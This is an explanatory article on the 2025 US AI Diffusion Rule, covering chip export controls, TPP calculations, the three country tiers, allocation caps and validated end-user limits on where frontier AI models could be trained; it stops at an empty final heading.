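# The 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule and the Attempt to Control Where Frontier AI Models Are Trained

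## What did US controls on AI chips cover before 2025?

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US regulation on the export of advanced AI chips and the most capable AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued it in January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency. The official text, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), divided countries into three groups and capped the computing power that most of them could buy. The rule was also the first US regulation to put the most advanced closed AI models under export control. Donald Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and removed most of it in November 2026.

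US controls on AI chips before the AI Diffusion Rule were narrower. From October 2022 they covered advanced chips bound for China, and from November 2023 they also covered more countries and the foreign branches of Chinese companies. Outside those limits, a data-center owner in Brazil or Malaysia could generally order as many of the best chips as it could pay for without a US licence. No control dealt specifically with trained models, and Chinese companies could often rent chips abroad that they could not import.

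### Why training takes tens of thousands of chips

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of mathematical operations. Numbers called model weights set how much each operation counts. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the output is meaningless. During training, the developer feeds the model large amounts of data, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. The finished weights are stored as a computer file, and anyone who has a copy can run the model or make more copies.

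Some developers publish a model's weights file, which makes it an open-weight model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file private and lets customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. Fine-tuning is further training that suits a finished model to some task, and it is usually much shorter than the original run. Inference means running the model to get answers. Training, fine-tuning and inference all use the same kinds of chips, but training a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) requires a great many of them at once, on a network fast enough for them to work as one machine.

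US regulators have used 10^26 operations to mark a very large training run. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when BIS wrote the rule, performs at best about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. One H100 at full speed would therefore take about 3,200 years to perform that many operations. In a real run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If they average 40 percent of full speed, finishing in three months takes about 32,000 H100s.

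For early 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let an approved company outside the closest US allies hold the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in one country. It set that limit roughly a year behind the cluster it expected the most advanced models to need. Ansari, an engineer at the University of Chester, estimates in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the compute used to train frontier models doubles about every six months.

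BIS does not count chips, because they differ so much in speed. It uses a score called total processing performance, or TPP. The law firm Mayer Brown quotes the legal definition in *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform. The formula doubles it because each step contains two operations. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. On 8-bit numbers the chip runs about twice as fast, but the bit length halves, so the score stays the same. TPP can also be added across chips to give a total for a data center or a country's purchases, and dividing that total by 15,800 converts it to H100-equivalents. The White House evidently used a similar conversion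 when it equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, an estimate that appears in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

Very few companies can supply chips of this class. The American company Nvidia designed most of those in use before 2025, and AMD and Google, also American, designed most of the alternatives. Taiwan's TSMC manufactured nearly all of them. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and on American design software and factory equipment. A US rule that applies to a handful of firms can therefore affect most of the world's supply.

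Ansari lists three properties that make computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that large training runs need, a government can stop buyers from getting the chips, and computing operations can be counted. He adds that this leverage depends on chip manufacturing being concentrated and will weaken as manufacturing spreads.

### How an export control works

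The legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which empowers the president to regulate exports and directs him to do so mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the congressional audit office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists sensitive goods, software and technology in the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a code. Advanced AI chips are under 3A090, and computers that contain them are under 4A090. The top category, 3A090.a, covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, which is less than a third of the H100's score. It also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance is high enough relative to their silicon area.

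Whether the seller of a listed item needs a licence, which is a permit from BIS, depends on where the item is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The requirement also applies after the item leaves the United States. Shipping a rack of H100s from California to Singapore is an export. Sending the rack on to Vietnam is a reexport under US law, even if everyone involved is foreign. Passing it to another company within Singapore is an in-country transfer, which can also need a licence.

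A licence exception is a standing permission for shipments that meet set conditions. In October 2023, for example, BIS created one called Notified Advanced Computing. It let sellers send China certain chips not meant for data centers if they notified BIS at least 25 days ahead and gave it the chance to object.

If no exception applies, the seller must apply for a licence, which BIS reviews under an announced policy. A presumption of approval means officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse it, while a presumption of denial means they will probably refuse it unless the applicant can persuade them otherwise. The review policy can matter more than the licence requirement itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, which has no default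 answer. Sellers still had to apply, but their chances of approval were far better.

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, so controls that applied only to goods shipped from the United States would have little reach. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US export law to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The wording for AI chips appears in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulation in an online archive of AI policy documents. The rule covers a listed chip bound for a named destination if the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose key equipment is such a product. An Nvidia processor shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a customer in Shanghai therefore needs a US licence, even though it never enters the United States. Until 2025 the named destinations were a limited set of countries,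 which the AI Diffusion Rule replaced with the word "worldwide".

### From China in 2022 to data centers in 2024

BIS first controlled AI chips as a class with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, released on 7 October 2022. The rule required sellers to get a licence before sending China advanced chips, computers containing them, or various items for use in a supercomputer there. It also restricted equipment China could use to make such chips itself. BIS justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation, weapons design and mass surveillance.

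The first version of the controls covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at a high rate. Nvidia used this loophole to make the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower connections but most of the computing power intact. A year after the first version, BIS dropped the connection test and judged chips by total processing performance (TPP) and performance per area. It made these changes in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023.

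The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to countries that US regulations list for national-security or missile-technology concerns, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations). The embargoed group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Regulators reviewed applications for the embargoed countries and Macau with a presumption of denial, and those for the other newly covered countries with a presumption of approval, unless the buyer had a parent company in the embargoed group.

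Since 17 November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau has needed a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates. A Chinese cloud company, for example, could not avoid the licence requirement by buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. This was the closest thing in the earlier controls to a worldwide limit, and it has outlasted the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

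In October 2024 BIS opened its validated end-user (VEU) programme, which had until then served trusted importers in China and India, to data centers. It had just made chips harder to buy in many countries but did not want to stop those sales. Data center owners in countries that needed licences, except embargoed ones, could now undergo a security review and then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The AI Diffusion Rule later split the programme in two and made it the main route to large clusters outside the closest US allies. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to feed data to their processors quickly enough.

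The figure of 10^26 operations came from a different branch of policy, Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than that amount of computing. It also required reports on computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s by the arithmetic above. Developers did not need permission to train a model or send it abroad. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then BIS had adopted 10^26 as the threshold above which the weights of a closed model could need an export licence.

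The controls largely did not cover remote access, which means using chips over a network by renting computing power from the data center that owns them. Because the hardware does not move, controls on shipments do not apply. A Chinese developer could rent H100s in a third country, train a model on them and bring home the weights. BIS (2026) acknowledged the problem when it announced its first rule aimed at such rentals, which it said was meant to prevent companies from getting around the chip controls through data centers in third countries. Ansari finds the same weakness in other parts of the system, because the controls depend on knowing who uses a chip after its sale and whether it has moved to another country, but include no technical means of finding out.

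### Dates of the AI Diffusion Rule

When companies complained in 2023 that the first chip controls had come with too little warning, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment and parts. BIS gave companies four months to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the deadline well into the next presidency.

- **13 January 2025:** The rule takes legal effect.
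- **15 January 2025:** BIS publishes it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.
- **12–13 May 2025:** The Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the rule. GAO gives two dates because the department issued the statement in two versions.
- **15 May 2025:** The original deadline for compliance passes without enforcement.
- **15 January 2026:** The later deadline for some data-center security terms passes too. Mayer Brown lists these as the security of chips and data, AI cybersecurity and the vetting of staff.
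- **19 November 2026:** A new BIS rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, as reported in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

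## Why did the Biden administration want a say in where frontier models are trained?

The Biden administration believed that AI was becoming central to military and economic strength, and it did not want the chips that train frontier models to accumulate in countries it could not rely on. It also wanted American companies to sell AI to as much of the world as possible. The AI Diffusion Rule was a compromise between these goals, so officials could present it as both a security measure and a way to promote exports.

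### The dangers officials named

BIS began the rule's preamble, where it explained its reasons, with the risk of misuse. Models were already helping people without special training write code and use scientific tools, and BIS expected better models to help people with bad intentions too. It cited a February 2024 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that warned of new military applications, easier routes to weapons of mass destruction, stronger cyberattacks and abuses such as mass surveillance. For example, BIS said, a model trained on chemical or biological data could supply protocols and troubleshooting that would let a non-expert make a weapon cheaply.

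The argument for controlling where models are trained depended more on China than on misuse. Misuse alone is a weak reason to care about location, because someone who wants help with a chemical weapon can ask a model hosted in Virginia as easily as one hosted in Dubai. In both cases, the obstacle is whatever safeguards the developer has built.

Chinese companies had found ways around the earlier chip controls. BIS wrote that they were buying chips through "foreign subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled destinations", according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). Since November 2023, sales to such subsidiaries had required a licence in every country, but a seller can apply for one only if it knows who owns the buyer. Other Chinese companies rented computing power from foreign data centers, which was mostly legal. Alan Estevez, who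 ran BIS, defended the rule the day after its release at CSIS, a Washington think tank. He said the chip controls had all been about impeding China's ability to build large language models that could threaten the United States and its allies, The National (2025) reported.

The administration also worried about theft. BIS thought the risk of evasion was even greater for model weights than for chips, because a copy can be sent across the world instantly. A government can also gain access to a data center on its own territory in ways that a distant hacker cannot. Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy write in Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) that advocates of an even stricter policy feared the host country might pass American technology to China, leave it open to cyber espionage, or even seize an American company's data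 center.

All of this assumed that the best models would continue to need very large clusters. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy describe the rule as based on the idea that scale, in computing power, data and users, would probably produce the next decade's major breakthroughs. BIS likewise treated the number of training operations as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. If that was right, a government that controlled large clusters could control who reached the frontier. The location of the largest clusters would matter much less if developers learned to do the same work with far fewer chips.

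### Data centers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia

Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) traces the rule to the spread of demand for large clusters beyond the United States in 2023 and 2024. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates wanted American computing power for their national AI plans, and Southeast Asian governments were investing heavily in data centers filled with Nvidia chips. US officials saw a large market but also close ties between the Gulf states and China. They worried that Chinese institutions might rent the chips remotely or build data centers through shell companies.

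The 2023 controls gave Washington bargaining power because Gulf buyers now needed licences. The main test was G42, an Emirati technology company with Chinese partners. After months of negotiation, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed equipment made by the Chinese telecoms and chip company Huawei, and partnered with Microsoft. In return, it gained access to Nvidia chips. Microsoft announced the agreement in April 2024, along with a $1.5 billion investment in G42.

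Microsoft and the administration both considered the agreement a success. It drew an important Gulf state away from Chinese suppliers, and the Emirati side accepted security measures overseen by an American company. But Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recall that officials never reached a broader agreement with the UAE government, and that Microsoft and the Emiratis grew frustrated as they waited for licences.

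G42 was also an unusually favourable case for conditional access. The company was rich, wanted the chips badly and had no Chinese supplier that could offer comparable ones in quantity. Its acceptance of American terms is therefore only weak evidence that a government such as India's would accept them.

Officials concluded that they could not repeat such negotiations country by country, so they tried to standardise the terms through the rule. American cloud companies could get approval to build in many countries as long as they kept Chinese users away from the restricted kinds of computing. Local companies could get a similar status by meeting security conditions. The White House (2025) also offered to double a country's chip cap if its government signed an agreement aligning its export controls, clean-energy policy and technology security with those of the United States.

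A second worry, which had less to do with China, was that American companies would move training abroad. Data centers that serve customers work better near them, because distance causes delays and some countries require companies to keep data within their borders. Training clusters don't have these constraints, so a developer can put them wherever electricity and money are easiest to get. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. If a Gulf government offered that power quickly and paid part of the cost, an American company had good reason to accept. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that without controls the United States would watch "yet another industry" move to countries with generous subsidies, flexible regulation and lower wages.

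This worry was mostly about the future, because when BIS issued the rule, most of the world's AI computing power was in the United States and American companies dominated the cloud market. Officials were trying to preserve that lead while it was still comfortable. Keeping the clusters in the United States also required enough electricity there. In their January commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued that the rule made sense only together with reforms to US permitting and energy policy. They doubted that the United States could connect new power fast enough on its own, and pointed to Australia, Canada and Norway as allies where American companies could build instead.

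### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Officials talked about limiting who has frontier models, limiting where developers train and store them, and spreading American AI on American terms. These aims overlap, but they can call for different policies. A government that cares only about who has the models could let a trusted company such as Microsoft train them anywhere. One that cares about location would restrict even that company, and one that mainly wants American AI to spread would restrict as little as possible.

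Officials were most explicit about where training should happen. In BIS's press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and its close allies. The White House wrote of "keeping frontier training at home" and said that "we do not offshore this critical technology". The caps fit this goal, since BIS set them to keep approved companies based outside the listed allies about a year behind the largest training clusters. BIS also required American cloud companies that wanted worldwide approval to keep at least half of their advanced chips in the United States, a kind of condition without precedent in US export regulations, according to Gibson Dunn.

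The rule can fairly be described as an attempt to confine frontier training to the United States and 18 allies. A French or Japanese developer, for example, could buy chips for training in its own country with hardly any restriction. The location requirements also reached beyond training, because they counted all of a company's advanced chips, including those used only to answer customers' questions. This is why *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, from the law firm Jenner & Block, could describe the aim more broadly as keeping most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries.

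The administration was less strict about where model weights were stored than about where models were trained. It cared mostly about who owned the weights and how well they were secured. The White House wanted the weights of the most advanced closed models "stored and used securely around the world", except in the embargoed countries. An American company could keep a copy of its best model in a Brazilian data center to serve Brazilian customers, if the data center met the security standards.

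In a passage that is hard to reconcile with the rest of its press release, BIS promised "secure and responsible" foreign entities and destinations access to the most advanced American models and to the large clusters needed to train them. This was accurate for companies in the listed allies. But the caps limited an approved company in India or the UAE to a cluster large enough to train models like the previous year's best, however good its security was.

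The administration was open about wanting to limit adversaries' access to frontier models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo wanted the most advanced technology kept "out of the hands of our foreign adversaries", and the White House fact sheet listed restrictions on transferring model weights to "non-trusted actors". Under the policy it described, countries of concern could use chips sold abroad for general purposes such as telecommunications and banking, but not to train advanced AI systems.

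Officials may also have wanted to keep friendly countries outside the list from having frontier developers of their own, but this is an inference. Barath Harithas draws it in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, which describes the rule as meant to lock in American advantage. Harithas (2025) predicts that countries in the middle group will respond by building a modest AI industry of their own to gain independence from Washington. Officials came closest to stating this aim in BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which says the three-year caps are meant to reduce the risks of "unchecked proliferation of the most advanced AI models and largest clusters", where "proliferation" would normally include spread to friendly countries.

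The legal text supports the inference to some extent. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a buyer in an allied country had to certify that it would not rent out the chips to train controlled models for any company based outside the United States and the listed allies. This ruled out an Indian start-up as well as a Chinese one, even though the training would take place on allied soil. BIS defended a parallel warning to cloud providers by arguing that digital weights might easily be moved to a restricted destination. That argument concerns leakage to China and does not require any objection to Indian developers as such. But if leakage had been BIS's only concern, one would expect it to have lifted the limit for developers who met some level of security, and it offered them no such option. BIS also did nothing to stop developers in 18 allied countries from competing with American ones, which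 counts against a purely commercial motive.

Officials promoted the spread of American AI more warmly than their other aims. The White House wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails", and it argued that faster approval for small orders and trusted companies would help American firms sell abroad. Officials also saw this as a security goal, reasoning that a country that depended on American chips and cloud services would have a reason to adopt American security standards and avoid relying on Chinese technology.

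The plan depended on buyers having no other supplier of advanced chips. Industry lobbyists warned that restricted countries would turn to Chinese suppliers, and the Carnegie Endowment's January commentary reports that this possibility figured prominently in the administration's deliberations. Officials answered that China could not yet meet its own demand for advanced chips. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centers with its advanced AI chips outside China, and Chinese buyers were still stockpiling and smuggling Western ones. This was a reasonable answer in January 2025, but US leverage would shrink as China's factories improved.

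### How designers and sympathetic analysts judged it

Some of the vocabulary for these trade-offs came from the Carnegie Endowment (2024). A month before the rule, it had described a "strategy of control" that would keep cutting-edge AI within a small club of US allies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy later presented the rule as a compromise between control, promotion and leverage. Control covers both who has the models and where they are, promotion means selling as much as possible, and leverage means selling in exchange for concessions. The day after the rule's release, Lennart Heim of RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, described a similar problem in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), which was how the United States could keep its lead while managing security risks and spreading useful technology. He explains the rule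 as an attempt to do so by using computing power as the point of leverage.

Phillips-Robins advised Raimondo on AI and export controls from 2023 to 2025, according to his Carnegie Endowment staff profile, *Alasdair Phillips-Robins*. Writing with Winter-Levy in May 2025, a week before companies had to comply with the rule, he still thought its basic structure made sense and recommended that the Trump administration keep some version of the country groups. They argued that controlling a few smuggling routes at a time would only move the smuggling, as happened when it spread to Southeast Asia after the 2023 restrictions on the Middle East and Central Asia.

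They also thought the Biden administration had made several mistakes. The list of favoured allies left out Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, which offended partners who posed little risk, and the rule did not set out how a country could join. They thought India needed a larger allocation, but that the exemption for small orders was too large. Each company could buy about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, more than most research projects needed, and a buyer with several shell organisations could assemble a large cluster without review. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed a limit of about 300, doubling each year for three years.

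One of their criticisms concerned the BIS rule that barred approved cloud companies from placing more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one country outside the listed allies. They thought this did little for security, because the companies already had to meet strict security conditions and keep at least three quarters of their chips in the United States and the listed allies. The critics would have kept the overall limit and let the companies choose among the remaining countries.

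Other supporters worried about whether BIS could run the system. CNAS (2025), a Washington national security think tank, endorsed the rule's core security aims in April 2025. Its analysts warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling. But they also noted that foreign partners were concerned about the rule's complexity, and urged the government to write only controls it could enforce.

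## Which countries and companies could buy chips, and how many?

The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to every country, including Britain and Japan, whereas earlier controls had covered only certain countries and buyers. The rule then allowed much of the trade through exceptions and special approvals. It applied to chips in category 3A090.a, computers containing them, and related software and technology.

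This gave BIS more leverage than a longer list of restricted countries would have, because a data-center company that wanted an exemption had to accept its conditions. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis of US AI policy, says this pressured these companies to track and regularly report where in the world they had put their advanced chips.

BIS also exempted two kinds of shipment that had little to do with large AI clusters. Some gaming cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, are fast enough to fall under 3A090.a, but sellers could ship them anywhere outside the embargoed countries and Macau because Nvidia does not market them for data centers. Private companies could also receive controlled chips to develop, package or store them, so a server factory did not need a licence for chips it would ship onward, though it could not use them to train a model.

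For other buyers, the limits depended on country, ownership and quantity. BIS measured quantity in total processing performance (TPP), and one H100 has a TPP of 15,824.

### The three tiers

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

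Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1. The other 17, including Austria, Greece, Poland, Portugal and the three Baltic states, were in Tier 2. Goods normally move freely inside the EU, but a company would have needed American authorisation to move a large number of H100s from Germany to Poland. Rhodium Group describes this as a fracture in the EU's internal market.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the 18 countries as having strong protection for technology and industries that fitted American security interests. CSIS sorts them into intelligence partners, close NATO allies and countries that matter to chip manufacturing. Because many NATO members were left out, CSIS infers that Washington also considered whether a country's export controls and enforcement matched American ones.

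Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the 23 countries under a US arms embargo. They included China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cambodia, Iraq, Lebanon, Nicaragua and Venezuela, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for all of them.

About 150 other countries made up Tier 2. The rule put Singapore, which buys F-35 fighter jets from the United States, in the same group as Yemen. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, takes this as a sign of how much smuggling American officials thought went through Singapore.

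The new rule eased the old controls for some Tier 2 countries and added limits for others. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the countries of Central Asia had needed a licence for any number of advanced chips since 2023. The new rule let their companies buy small quantities without one, and set out how many more they could expect to obtain. Malaysia, India and Brazil had faced no limit before, so the rule only restricted them.

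### Location and ownership

How the rule treated a buyer depended on where it would keep the chips and where its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, had its headquarters. Patel and colleagues give the example of Volvo, the Swedish carmaker, which BIS would have treated as a Chinese buyer even in Sweden because its majority owner is the Chinese company Geely.

The main combinations for a large order, above the small-order limit, were as follows.

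| Ultimate parent based in | Chips located in | What the buyer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Tier 1 | A one-time certification, but no licence |
| Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Universal or national VEU status, or a licence |
| Tier 2 | Tier 1 | National VEU status, or a licence with a presumption of approval |
| Tier 2 | Tier 2 | National VEU status, or a licence within the country allocation |
| Tier 3 | Anywhere | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
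| Anywhere | Tier 3 | A licence, with a presumption of denial |

The White House said that "no restrictions" applied to chip sales to the 18 allies, which was nearly true for companies based there. A French company buying chips for a data center in France only had to sign the certification about rented training, which also barred it from passing the chips to anyone outside Tier 1 without permission. The seller had to send BIS this certification only if the buyer was receiving at least 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100-equivalents, according to AGORA's copy of the regulation.

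Not every company operating in those countries could use the exception. The London branch of an Indian company, for example, could not, because its parent was in Tier 2. Patel and colleagues conclude that such a company would have needed national VEU status to install many chips in a Tier 1 country. The regulation also let the company apply for an ordinary licence, which BIS would review with a presumption of approval because the chips were going to an ally.

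The text was less clear about an American company that wanted chips in Brazil but had no VEU status. One paragraph gave a presumption of approval to any company based in Tier 1, without specifying where the chips had to be. Another limited licensed shipments to each Tier 2 country. In its published answers to questions, BIS confirmed that the company's chips would have counted against Brazil's limit, but did not say whether it would have refused the company once other buyers had used up that limit.

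### Small orders

Any buyer outside Tier 3 could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, equal to 1,700 H100s, without a licence, unless its parent company was based in Tier 3. CSIS estimates that 50,000 H100s would cost roughly $1.25 billion, which implies about $42 million for 1,700.

BIS counted purchases by ultimate parent, so a company could not get around the limit by ordering through several subsidiaries. Sellers had to ship directly to the buyer, not through distributors. Before shipping, they had to get a statement that the buyer had not yet reached its limit for the year, and send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. They also had to notify BIS before making shipments of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. They did not have to wait for BIS's consent in any of these cases.

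The exception for small orders depended on buyers being honest about who owned them, so Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy worried about shell organisations. Patel and colleagues note that Huawei had already used a complicated network of shell companies to get chips and manufacturing tools, and they expected the US government to be similarly unprepared for small orders. The exception would at least have given investigators more paperwork than they had before.

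According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of orders were small enough to qualify for the exception. Most customers would therefore not have needed a licence, but the exception could still have covered only a small share of chips, because one order for 100,000 chips contains as many as a thousand orders for 100.

### The country allocation

A Tier 2 buyer without VEU status that wanted more than 1,700 chips needed an ordinary licence. BIS would review the application with a presumption of approval until licences for the buyer's country reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents. After that, it would follow a policy of denial. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), from the law firm Perkins Coie, interprets this to mean that BIS would refuse every application.

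Each country's allocation of 50,000 had to last from 2025 to 2027, so a country that used it all in 2025 would get nothing more by this route for two years. Chips that arrived before 2025, small orders, and chips for companies with VEU status did not count toward the allocation. BIS set up a public dashboard to show how much of each country's allocation it had licensed.

Buyers would have drawn on a country's allocation in the order BIS licensed them. Sellers had to attach a purchase order to each application, and BIS would normally license no more chips than the order covered. This made it harder for a company to reserve part of the allocation before it had a real project, but one large project could still take all of it. Patel and colleagues calculate that a single cloud company could use up a country's allocation with a cluster of about 13,000 GB300s, Nvidia's next generation of chips,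 at a cost of around $1 billion.

Every Tier 2 country had the same allocation regardless of size, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, got as much as Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000. A country could change its allocation only through an agreement with the US government, which could double it to about 100,000 H100-equivalents. No country was listed for the doubled allocation when BIS published the rule.

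The allocation was small compared with what some Tier 2 countries were building. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis data, reports that Malaysia had 100 megawatts of data-center capacity in 2023 and expected about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027. At 700 watts each, 50,000 H100s draw 35 megawatts. Even if cooling and other equipment doubled that, they would use about 2 percent of Malaysia's planned capacity. Not all of the rest was for AI, but CSIS says nearly half suited the newest Nvidia chips. Most of those chips could have come only through companies with VEU status.

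Each country's cap was a fixed amount of computing power, so it would allow fewer chips as newer ones with a higher TPP came out. By CSIS's conversion, 50,000 H100s equal about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,200 GB300s. CSIS also describes the caps as shrinking over time for this reason, but measured in computing power, only a capped country's share of the world total would shrink, as buyers in Tier 1 kept adding chips without a limit.

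### National validated end users

A company that wanted a large cluster in one country could apply for National VEU status. Applicants could come from Tier 1 or from Tier 2, such as an Indian conglomerate or an Emirati cloud provider. An approved company could receive chips until its holdings in that country reached a cap, which rose every quarter.

The cap began at 633 million TPP, or about 40,000 H100-equivalents, in the first quarter of 2025. It rose by 20,000 a quarter to 100,000 at the end of 2025 and 120,000 in early 2026, then by 50,000 a quarter to 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000, or 5.064 billion TPP, for all of 2027. The cap limited a company's total chips, not its annual purchases, so a company with 100,000 chips at the end of 2025 could add only 20,000 the next quarter. Chips that failed or were lost or resold no longer counted.

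The cap applied separately to each company in each country. Covington notes that several national VEUs could operate in the same country, each with its own full cap. Three approved companies in India could therefore have held a total of 960,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, nearly 20 times the country's ordinary allocation. One company could also have held up to 320,000 in each country where BIS approved it. The regulation did not limit the number of approvals, so the total depended on how many BIS granted.

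BIS used an imaginary company, ABC, to explain how the two limits worked together. Chips that ABC bought under ordinary licences counted against the allocation of the country where it operated. Once ABC became a national VEU, it had its own limit, and its later purchases did not use any more of the country's allocation.

VEU status was much harder to get than an ordinary licence. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed it. The applicant had to meet detailed standards for buildings, networks and staff, and had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips or certain networking equipment from Chinese companies. It also had to list its current and potential customers. BIS asked how the applicant could verify that its chips had not left the country, and suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby.

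The applicant's government might have to act as well. One part of the regulation said that Washington "may" seek assurances from the government of the country concerned before approving a national VEU. Another required an arrangement between the two governments for applicants based in Tier 2. A company that met every technical standard might therefore still have had to wait for governments to finish negotiating. According to CSIS, the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy would review each application.

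CSIS thought such delays could determine who built data centers in Tier 2. Developers usually borrow heavily to build them and need paying customers soon after they open. An owner in Malaysia whose application was still under review would have a building with empty racks and loans to repay. CSIS expected many such owners to lease the space to an American cloud company that already had approval.

### Universal validated end users

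That approval was universal VEU status, which was open only to companies whose ultimate parent was in Tier 1. A universal VEU could build data centers in any Tier 1 or Tier 2 country under a single authorisation. BIS planned to decide complete applications within 30 days "as appropriate" and promised not to add requirements beyond its published guidelines. An approved company had to give BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a data center in a new location.

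A universal VEU could own any number of chips, but BIS limited where it could put them. The limits were percentages of all the advanced AI computing power owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. The company could keep no more than 25 percent outside Tier 1 countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside Tier 1. A US company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

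An American company that owned one million H100-equivalents would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could install up to 250,000 in Tier 2, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four countries to use the full amount. If it used the full amount and kept only the minimum at home, the other 250,000 would go to allies such as Australia or Norway. A Japanese company of the same size could keep 750,000 in Japan and none in the United States.

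The 70,000 chips that this American company could install in Malaysia would exceed Malaysia's entire ordinary allocation and would not count against it. Under the 7 percent limit, each additional chip in Malaysia would require about 13 more elsewhere, so the company would need about 1.43 million in total to install 100,000 there. The White House expected the 7 percent share to amount to hundreds of thousands of chips, although a company would have needed almost three million H100-equivalents in total to install even 200,000 in a single Tier 2 country.

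The limits of 25 and 50 percent would have changed little at first for the biggest American cloud companies. Patel and colleagues found that all of them had well over half of their computing power in the United States and would keep safely more than 75 percent in Tier 1 for the next few years. The 7 percent limit mattered more to companies that had concentrated their foreign investment in one country. Oracle planned to spend $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS thought this would probably put the company over the limit unless it expanded quickly elsewhere.

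Such a company may have been able to use national VEU status instead. The regional shares applied only to universal VEUs, and BIS said that companies from every country outside Tier 3 could apply for national status "with certain limitations". Under a national approval for Malaysia, an American company could have installed up to 320,000 H100-equivalents there by 2027, regardless of their share of its total. Morrison Foerster reads the rule more narrowly and describes national status as a route for companies that could not get universal status.

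### How far each limit was from a frontier training run

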